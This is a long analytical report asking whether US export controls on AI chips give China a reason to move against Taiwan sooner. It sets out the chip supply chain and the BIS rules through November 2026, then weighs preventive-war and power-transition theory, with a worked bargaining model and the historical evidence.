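# Do AI chip export controls give China a reason to act against Taiwan sooner?

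## The chips, the controls and Taiwan

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, which companies use to build and run large artificial intelligence models. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of these chips on the island, which the Chinese government claims and has never ruled out taking by force. One argument is that if the restrictions leave China further behind every year, and if AI matters a great deal for military and economic power, Chinese leaders might decide that attacking Taiwan soon is better than waiting. The opposing argument is that China should keep the peace until it can make its own chips and tools, because it still depends on foreign ones.

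### Making an AI chip

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and an AI chip does many of them at once. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of Nvidia, a Californian company that began with chips for video games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to train AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs.

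Nvidia designs its chips and pays foundries, companies that manufacture other firms' designs, to make them. This arrangement spares a designer the tens of billions of dollars that its own factories would cost. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, traces this division of labour to the founding of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987.

A finished AI chip has three main inputs, according to the research group Epoch AI. The logic die is the silicon that does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the die and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a common base. TSMC makes the die about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks later.

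Several countries each control a step in this process that the others cannot quickly replace. To make the die, a foundry uses light to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Micron of the United States is the third supplier. TSMC does most of the packaging itself, and specialists such as ASE in Taiwan handle further packaging and testing.

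High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging were scarcer than logic dies in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic dies. A rival foundry that could make good dies would therefore still have been short of memory and packaging, and much of the packaging is also done in Taiwan.

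Published figures for Taiwan's share of chip production measure different things. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that market includes ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips of all kinds above 90%, and Epoch AI uses a figure of about 90%. The Taipei Times (2026) cites a report that TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation and AMD's MI300X. Taiwan's own share is a little lower than TSMC's because the company now also runs plants in Arizona.

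### What Beijing claims and what Washington has promised

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. Japan ruled the island from 1895 to 1945, when the Republic of China took over. Four years later the Communists won the civil war on the mainland, and the defeated Nationalist government moved to Taipei. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan but regards it as a province, and its leaders see unification as unfinished business from the civil war. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. TSMC opened 38 years after the split, so any motive related to chips would add to one China already had.

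Beijing has also increased its military pressure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) counts 20 Chinese military flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2019 and 3,075 in 2024.

The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It acknowledges the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but does not endorse it. In the Taiwan Relations Act of the same year, Congress committed the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive arms, maintaining the American capacity to resist force against the island, and treating any such force as a matter of "grave concern". The act does not promise that the United States would fight, and presidents have mostly left that question open on purpose, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Chinese planners therefore have to plan without knowing how likely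 American intervention is.

Some people in Taiwan and Washington think the chip industry raises that probability. Their claim that Taiwan's role in chipmaking deters a Chinese attack is called the silicon shield. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that joint work on AI chips could strengthen the shield by tying American interests more closely to Taiwan's, but it also finds that US pressure to move production to America has made Taiwanese people doubt the shield.

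### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. Its rules apply to factories in Taiwan because US law covers many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and every advanced foundry uses American tools and software.

BIS issued the first set of controls on 7 October 2022. They required exporters to get a licence before sending China chips above certain performance levels, computers containing such chips, or equipment for making advanced chips. The performance levels were based on both how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to be exported without a licence. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington,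 estimates that Chinese companies obtained about 790,000 of them.

BIS closed that route in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It stopped testing link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. Nvidia again designed a chip to meet the new limits, the H20, which calculates much more slowly than its best products but has fast memory.

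In December 2024, BIS tightened controls on the inputs used to make AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and widened the controls on chipmaking tools, including tools made outside the United States. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work.

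The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its policy on sales to China changed direction more than once that year. It stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea in October, and in December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, if it paid the US government 25% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip.

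### H200 licensing in 2026

BIS put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant showed a strong reason for an exception. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

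Sales to China come with strict conditions. An exporter must certify that they will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers. In total, it may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the country on their way to China, and the US government collects its 25% as a tariff when they enter. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so even the loosest version of the policy aims to preserve an American lead.

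Few H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Sales then rose quickly, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

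On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by then, but Beijing was restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval. Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive on 23 November, still wants to sell to China. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), covered his case to Congress on 1 December and reported no restart of shipments.

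### The November 2026 rule

While Nvidia was stopping its H200 shipments, BIS closed a much older gap. In 2009, and again in 2014, it had taken the view that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, explains that a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could lawfully ship to China.

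The new rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out its parts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The central part covers remote access. Anyone who exports or transfers AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. By comparison, CSIS put the largest American training runs of 2025 at about 100,000 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting work among them. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

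The November rule also gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to rebut BIS's existing presumption that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have AI chips made at TSMC by describing them as something else.

BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as citing a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. Finally, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing a year and a half earlier.

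In early December 2026 a Chinese company that wants computing power faces these rules:

| What the company wants | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced chips (Blackwell) | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
| H200 or equivalent, shipped from the US to China | Licence possible case by case; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| The same chips for its own data centre abroad | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
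| Rented compute in a foreign data centre | Supplier needs a licence above 12 million TPP |
| AI chips of its own design from a foreign foundry | BIS presumes that they are restricted, with fewer ways to rebut this |
| High-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking tools | Licence needed under the rules of 2022 to 2024 |
| EUV lithography machines | The Dutch government does not license sales to China |

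Congress may go further. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News, lists several bills, including proposals to let Congress review chip licences for China and to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Within twenty months Washington banned the H20, allowed it, licensed a much better chip and then restricted rented compute. On the day BIS announced the November rule, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back other chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. A planner in Beijing could reasonably expect the controls to tighten, but would struggle to predict by how much, or whether a summit might loosen them again.

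### The argument for a closing window

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position to fight or bargain later. A closing window is the period in which the state expects force to achieve more than it would later. The argument that such a window exists for AI chips has five premises.

1. **The gap will grow.** The computing gap is the ratio of US to Chinese compute. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips installed and China about 4.6 million, roughly three to one, before allowing for the better performance of the American ones. The premise needs more than a large gap. It needs one that widens, and that controls help to widen.

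2. **The gap will become a lasting loss of power.** More compute has to produce better AI, and better AI has to produce military or economic advantages that China could not later undo. The strongest version involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Harithas reports a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty".

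3. **Force against Taiwan would prevent or reduce that loss.** China might capture the chip plants and use them. Or it might settle for denial, which means stopping everyone else from receiving their output. Denial could help China in relative terms even if every plant lay in ruins, since the United States and its allies now buy most of what the plants produce.

4. **Waiting, or a cheaper remedy, is worse.** China can also build its own chips, smuggle foreign ones, write software that needs less compute, or trade concessions for looser controls. War has to look better than all of these, after counting the chance of losing it.

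5. **China's leaders believe all this and accept the risk.** The risk includes war with the United States. What moves a government is its own estimate of the other four points, so leaders who wrongly believed in a closing window could still act on it, and leaders who failed to see a real one would not.

Harithas, writing for CSIS, gives reasons for the first two premises but does not predict a war. He describes a patient strategy in which Beijing pools the chips it has, hides its progress and looks for ways around EUV. The argument also tends to confuse the effect of the controls with the overall gap in compute. American companies would probably have had more compute than Chinese ones even without export controls, since they spend far more on it. The controls give China an additional reason to attack only to the extent that they widen or prolong the gap, or leave China with less to lose if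 Taiwan's plants stop.

The rival argument is that the controls give Beijing a reason to put off any use of force, at least until its own factories can replace what it would lose in a war. On this view, China cannot yet make enough advanced chips for itself, a war would cut off the foreign chips, memory and tools it still obtains, and each year of peace brings it closer to meeting its own demand.

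## Preventive war and closing windows

Both arguments about Taiwan concern timing. China's claim to the island does not change from year to year, so the claim alone cannot explain why its leaders would rather fight soon than in ten years, or the reverse. Political scientists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly using wars that began before microchips existed.

### Prevention, preemption and opportunism

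Much of the vocabulary of preventive war comes from Jack Levy of Rutgers University. His *Preventive War* (2011) describes prevention as the use of military force to stop the balance of power from shifting towards a rival. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly for this reason. Russia was close to finishing the Trans-Siberian railway, which would let it send more troops to East Asia, and was enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur.

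Leaders start a preemptive war when they think an attack is imminent and want the advantage of striking first. In June 1967, for example, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. According to Levy, leaders who preempt would prefer no war but feel they have no choice, while leaders who act preventively want a war soon because they expect a worse one later.

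Opportunism requires only that a rival be briefly distracted, even if the state that acts faces no imminent attack or long decline. French troops protected the Pope's rule over Rome until August 1870, when France called them home to fight Prussia. The Italian army took the city the next month. Italy had a better chance that autumn than it was likely to have again soon, even though it was not losing ground to France over the long run.

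A state can therefore face a closing window for two reasons: its rival may be growing stronger for good, or its rival may be weak for a moment. The chip argument is about a lasting shift in power. If China attacked because a war elsewhere had tied down the US Navy, that would be opportunism and would have little to do with export controls. Writers on AI often mix up these terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state builds superintelligent AI. Levy would call such a war preventive unless that state was about to attack.

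Levy prefers to treat prevention as a motive that may contribute to a war, since most wars have several causes. He knows of no case in which this motive alone was enough to cause one. For Taiwan, the useful question is therefore how much a chip gap would add to China's existing motives.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and property, so in principle both sides could do better by agreeing beforehand to roughly the division they expect fighting to produce. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning a disputed territory, and each side's losses from a war would equal a tenth of the territory's value. The first state can expect 50% of the value from fighting and the second 30%. Both would prefer any division that gives the first state between 50% and 70% to a war.

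James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why states fail to reach bargains that both would prefer to war. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem: a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, because no court or police force can hold it to its word.

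Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have offered to restrain itself, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have pursued one.

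Fearon writes that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. It need not expect an attack, and war can start without anyone being mistaken or unusually aggressive. Beijing could reason the same way about Taiwan without expecting the United States to attack China. Washington might promise never to support formal independence for the island, but if AI made the United States far stronger, a future president could drop the promise at little risk.

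Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by avoiding war. To prevent war, the rising state, which is weaker today, must buy off the state that is stronger today. It can hand over everything in dispute this year, but it cannot credibly promise to be generous next year, when it will be able to get more by fighting.

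Powell's formula gives the shift in power needed to make war rational for governments that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war would destroy 20% of the value of what is at stake, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy a third, the fall must exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

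### The condition for war

In a simplified version of Fearon's model, the whole stake is worth 1 per year. The discount factor d measures patience. With d = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit now, and holding the stake forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. The declining state's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 from next year on. A war harms it by an amount c, measured in years of the whole stake.

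War now is worth:

p1/(1 − d) − c

Peace is worth at most:

1 + d × (the larger of 0 and p2/(1 − d) − c)

The 1 is the most the rising state can offer this year, which is the whole stake. From next year it will offer only enough to make the declining state indifferent between accepting and fighting, so peace will be worth exactly as much to the declining state as a war would be at that point. The zero applies if a war would by then be worth less than nothing to the declining state, because it would not fight even if it were offered nothing.

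War is rational when the first quantity exceeds the second. Fearon writes this condition as d × P2 − P1 > c × (1 − d)², where P1 and P2 are the rising state's chances of winning. The two versions are equivalent as long as a later war would still be worth something to the declining state.

This example uses d = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5. According to Fearon, Japan's chief of staff also gave his country an even chance of winning in February 1904, provided it attacked immediately. If c = 3, war now is worth 5 − 3 = 2. Peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 × p2 − 3), which is less than 2 when p2 is below about 0.41. The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

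| Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | War pays if p2 falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | Never |

Raising the cost of war, c, barely changes the threshold at first, because a higher cost also weakens the threats the declining state can make next year, so it cannot avoid the cost by waiting. But once c passes 4, war now is worth less than a single year of the best possible peace, and the declining state will not fight even if its later chances fall to zero.

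In this model, a more patient government has a stronger reason to go to war early, because it gives more weight to the many years in which it would be weaker. With c = 3 and d = 0.95, war is better than waiting once p2 falls below about 0.47, but with d = 0.8 it never is. China's leaders are often said to think in decades, which here would make them more sensitive to a lasting decline, though people usually cite it as a reason to expect them to wait.

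The "never" in the last row assumes that a rival would give China the whole stake for a year, which no rival will do. If peace this year is worth only 0.4, war becomes the better choice once p2 falls below about 0.46, even with c = 4.5. The "never" still holds as long as the present arrangement gives the declining state at least half of what it wants. Beijing does not govern Taiwan, but the status quo gives it some of what it wants, including trade with the island and the absence of a formal declaration of independence. How much Beijing values these benefits matters as much as any forecast of chip production.

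### What a chip shortage changes

Applied to Taiwan, p is China's chance of prevailing over the island, including against any American forces that intervene, rather than its chance of leading the world in AI. The United States could go from having three times China's compute to ten times without changing p2, if the extra compute made no difference in a war in the Taiwan Strait.

Suppose the American lead reduced China's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.45. With d = 0.9 and c = 3, waiting would be worth up to 2.35 and war now only 2, so China would do better to wait. If its chance fell to 0.35, waiting would be worth at most 1.45, so war now would be better. The chip argument therefore holds only if the lead has a fairly large military effect that other changes don't offset, since p2 also depends on things like the size of China's navy and Taiwan's stock of missiles.

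An AI lead could also increase China's losses in a later war. In the worked example, raising those losses by the value of holding the stake for one year has the same effect as lowering p2 by ten percentage points.

Taiwan's chip plants could also become less important over the next ten years if TSMC builds more of its capacity in Arizona. That would give China a reason to hurry only if taking the island now would stop the loss. If the plants would lose importance whoever governs Taiwan, or if a war would wreck them, China would gain less from attacking today as well as later.

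The controls may matter more through c, the cost of war, than through p2. If China buys few advanced chips from Taiwan's plants, it loses less when the plants stop producing. If this lowered the cost of war from 4.5 to 3, China would move from the last row of the table to the second, where a large enough decline does justify war. But for the cost to fall that far, chips would have to account for a very large part of it. The cost also includes the soldiers and ships China would lose, sanctions, and the danger of nuclear war, which the controls don't reduce.

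Levy's list of conditions includes one the formula leaves out, which is that leaders should consider how soon a rival could rebuild the source of strength they plan to strike. A delay of a few years may not be worth the risk. Denial would give China only as much time as TSMC's customers needed to replace the lost capacity elsewhere.

Levy also points out that formal models treat power as a single quantity, whereas leaders usually worry about something specific. In 1914 German leaders worried about the Russian army, and in the 1930s the British government worried most about German aircraft. The shifts most likely to provoke an attack are those that cross a military threshold, and the clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. A growing lead in compute crosses no obvious military threshold. AGI might be one, which helps explain why the strongest versions of the chip argument rely on it.

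### Bargaining over the source of power

If a shift in power makes war attractive, the rising state could try to reduce the shift. Fearon notes that it may even have an incentive to give away part of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory once sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains elsewhere. In 2011, Chadefaux, a political scientist then at ETH Zurich, took this further with a model in which shifts in power never lead to war as long as states can negotiate over what makes them powerful. In the model, war occurs only when such negotiation is impossible or too burdensome, and either third parties or domestic politics can make it so.

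AI chips suit this kind of bargain better than most sources of power. A government can license the sale of 100,000 processors to a rival, but it cannot easily transfer population or economic growth. Delivered chips also solve part of the commitment problem, because Washington cannot easily take them back. A promise to license more is much less credible, given how often American policy has changed since 2025.

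Beijing held up imports of H200s that Washington had already approved, which is some evidence against the closing-window argument. Leaders who thought they were about to lose Taiwan because of a chip shortage would probably have taken all the chips on offer.

### Uncertain and slow shifts

The basic model takes the shift in power as given, and both sides see it coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments that a government chooses to make. If the other side can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. But when a state might invest in secret and finish before its rival can stop it, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that any such programme exists.

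Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In an article for the blog The Duck of Minerva, they argue that Washington feared Iraqi nuclear weapons, could not establish that Iraq had stopped working on them, and expected fairly small losses from a war. The United States did not attack North Korea, which actually had a nuclear programme but could do enormous damage with conventional weapons. In this theory, the chance of war depends on the size of the feared shift in power relative to the expected losses from fighting, and on how well one side can see what the other is doing.

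David Lake, another political scientist, instead blames cognitive bias and self-delusion, because US leaders ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programme. On either account, the United States acted because it wrongly believed its window to act was closing, and Chinese leaders could make the same mistake.

Compute is only partly like a secret weapons programme. American companies announce their spending on data centres, and outsiders can estimate how many chips they install. Beijing can observe less well how much military advantage those chips will produce, or how soon. The theory of Debs and Monteiro also gives a reason to doubt that the danger is obvious. If everyone could see that the American build-up would provoke an attack on Taiwan, Washington would slow it down. It has not, so American leaders presumably doubt that the build-up would provoke an attack, or expect to deter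 one by other means.

The speed of a power shift also matters. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, regard large and rapid shifts in economic power as "exceedingly rare". If AI works mainly by raising economic growth, it may change the balance of power too gradually for the basic model to predict war. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) extends the model over many periods and finds that a slow but persistent decline can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. Several years without an attack under export controls would therefore be weak evidence that the controls had created no motive to attack.

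### How often states act on closing windows

Richard Ned Lebow asked the empirical question in the title of a 1984 article, *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Levy lists large shifts in power that did not lead to preventive war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop either from getting nuclear weapons.

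*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) estimates how many of the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive. It uses existing databases that record who started each war and which states wanted to change the status quo, and counts a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. The best estimate is 29%, or about 23 wars, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. The share was 15% to 18% for the years up to 1900 and 30% to 39% after 1945.

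The databases do not record whether an attack was imminent, so Lindley could not separate preemption from prevention. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. If Reiter is right, most of Lindley's 23 or so wars were preventive, or the coding rule misclassified them.

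That rule also makes the 29% hard to apply to Taiwan. Because China wants to change the island's status, Lindley's method would class a Chinese attack as a revisionist war, even if China attacked when it did because it feared its window was closing. His figure could therefore leave out the kind of war at issue here.

Lindley and Levy disagree about which states start preventive wars. In Lindley's data, the states that started preemptive and preventive wars had less than half the power of those they attacked, which he reads as a sign of desperation. Levy thinks that states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing, and treats Japan in 1941 as an important exception. China would have less compute than the United States but would be much stronger than Taiwan alone, so how these findings apply to it depends heavily on whether its leaders expect the United States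 to fight.

A count of wars cannot show how often windows close peacefully. Researchers would also need to know what leaders expected in years when no war began, which is difficult because most data record the power states had, not the power others thought they would have. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to predict states' future power, then uses those predictions to explain which states started wars against which others. As one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to attack it.

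This finding is the most direct statistical support for the theory. But it concerns relative risk, and war between any two states in a given year is so rare that its probability can rise a lot and still be small. The result also depends on the assumption that leaders' expectations resembled the model's predictions.

Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty because the researchers set the odds. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the player representing the rising power made an offer, and the other player accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning a fight increased between the stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the increase was smaller, as the theory predicts. The result shows that people can follow the logic of a closing window when they are given the odds. Governments have to guess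 the odds, and they stand to lose far more than players in an experiment.

The type of government may also matter. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller, 1992) found that declining authoritarian powers had preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy had ever started one. Levy judges the claim about democracies too strong, both in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008) and in his later article, although he finds it plausible that they face more constraints. China's leaders do not have to win elections, so they would face weaker constraints of this kind.

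States that start wars lose many of them. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the initiators won 55% of 79 large interstate wars between 1815 and 1991, but only 43% of those since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945. These figures give a rough starting point for p1. With d = 0.9, an initiator with a 55% chance of winning can justify a war with losses worth up to 4.5 years of the stake, while one with a 33% chance can justify losses worth about 2.3 years. A Chinese leader would estimate the odds from the military balance in the Taiwan Strait, not from a historical average, but many of the leaders who started those 23 wars presumably expected to win too.

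This evidence doesn't yield a probability of war over Taiwan, because the cases are few and very different from one another, and only a handful involve states with nuclear weapons. Even if ten past windows closely resembled the present one and no war followed in any of them, the true chance of war in each could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) gives a deeper reason for caution, which is that the conditions in Fearon's theory are necessary for war but not sufficient. Gartzke compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The historical record can support a claim that a larger expected decline makes an attack more likely, but planners in Washington can't use it to determine whether one more round of export controls would lead China to attack.

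## Power transition: rising, declining and peaking states

Models of preventive war represent a state's power as a single number, which is hard to do for China. Agee (2025) cites China's economy, now the world's second largest, and its modernised military as evidence that it has clearly risen. But export controls hold it back in AI chips, which may matter more in future than either. Whether China faces a closing window to act against Taiwan depends on what its leaders count as power. Scholars can't settle that for them, because the discipline of international relations has no agreed meaning for power, even though it is the field's defining concept (Drezner, 2019).

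Theories of shifting power also differ on which states are dangerous. In power-transition theory, the danger comes from a challenger that catches up with the leading state. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, worries about a dominant state that expects to decline, while Hal Brands and Michael Beckley worry about a rising state whose growth stalls.

### War near parity

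A.F.K. Organski set out power-transition theory in his 1958 book *World Politics*. In his account, the strongest state builds an international order of rules and alliances that mostly benefits itself and its friends. Other countries industrialise later, and some catch up. A country content with the order can overtake the leader peacefully, but a dissatisfied one may fight to change the rules once it has a fair chance of winning. War is therefore most likely when a dissatisfied challenger is close to parity, which later researchers set at 80% of the leader's power. The theory contradicts the older idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

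Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by gross national product and compared the few strongest countries in pairs over successive periods from 1860 onwards.

| Relation between the two countries | Cases | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

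If war had occurred at random in five of these twenty cases, all five would have been overtakings only about 1.6% of the time. But the cases are few, and they are not independent, because the study covered four wars (the Franco-Prussian, the Russo-Japanese and the two world wars) and must have counted at least one of them in more than one case. Half of the overtakings also happened without a war.

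Graham Allison of Harvard later made a similar idea famous as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. Allison counted 16 episodes in which a rising state caught up with a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, objects to how both studies chose their cases. Allison's list omits the Opium Wars, the Spanish-American War, and peaceful overtakings such as Japan's of Britain, France and Germany. Chan also accuses Organski and Kugler of starting from four wars and ignoring peaceful transitions. That charge is too strong, since their results include five peaceful overtakings, but his complaint about which countries they compared is more serious. They did not count the United States as a contender even in 1938, so they left out its overtaking of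 Britain, and they treated both world wars as German challenges to British leadership.

Jack Levy agrees about the world wars. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), he reviews an earlier book by Chan and writes that German leaders in 1914 saw Russia as the main threat. But he does not think the peaceful rise of the United States refutes the theory, because the Americans were arguably satisfied with the order Britain had built and only wanted a larger share of its benefits.

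That defence needs a way to measure satisfaction before the outcome is known. Researchers have tried using the similarity of two countries' alliances and the interest rates they can borrow at, but no measure is generally accepted. Without one, a defender of the theory can explain any peaceful overtaking by deciding afterwards that the challenger was satisfied.

The theory is also vague about when a challenger will attack, which is a serious problem when the question is whether China would act sooner. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it overtook the leader, but in 1980 he and Kugler found that it attacked afterwards. Ronald Tammen and colleagues reported in a 2000 book that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy points out that a challenger that attacks early will probably lose, so it has a reason to follow Deng Xiaoping's advice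 to bide its time. Chan concluded in 2008 that China was unlikely to start a confrontation.

In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) assessed the power transition research programme by the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard of whether changes to a theory lead to new, testable predictions or merely protect it from contrary evidence. They judged the programme healthy overall but found signs of degeneration in its treatment of when these wars begin, who starts them and why. J. Patrick Rhamey, another reviewer in the collection by DiCicco and colleagues, replies that none of this affects the core claim, which is only that parity makes war more probable. Even if he is right, a planner cannot use that claim to predict when a war would begin.

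Whether China has reached parity depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, its economy is a little under two-thirds the size of the American one, below the 80% threshold for parity. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, it passed the American economy in the mid-2010s. Chan thinks both figures overstate China's power because they measure sheer size. A widely used index based on steel, energy, population and troops put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States shortly before the Soviet collapse. Chan would give more weight to income per person, which in 2019 was 6.4 times higher in the United States at market rates, and to the ability to lead in new industries such as information technology.

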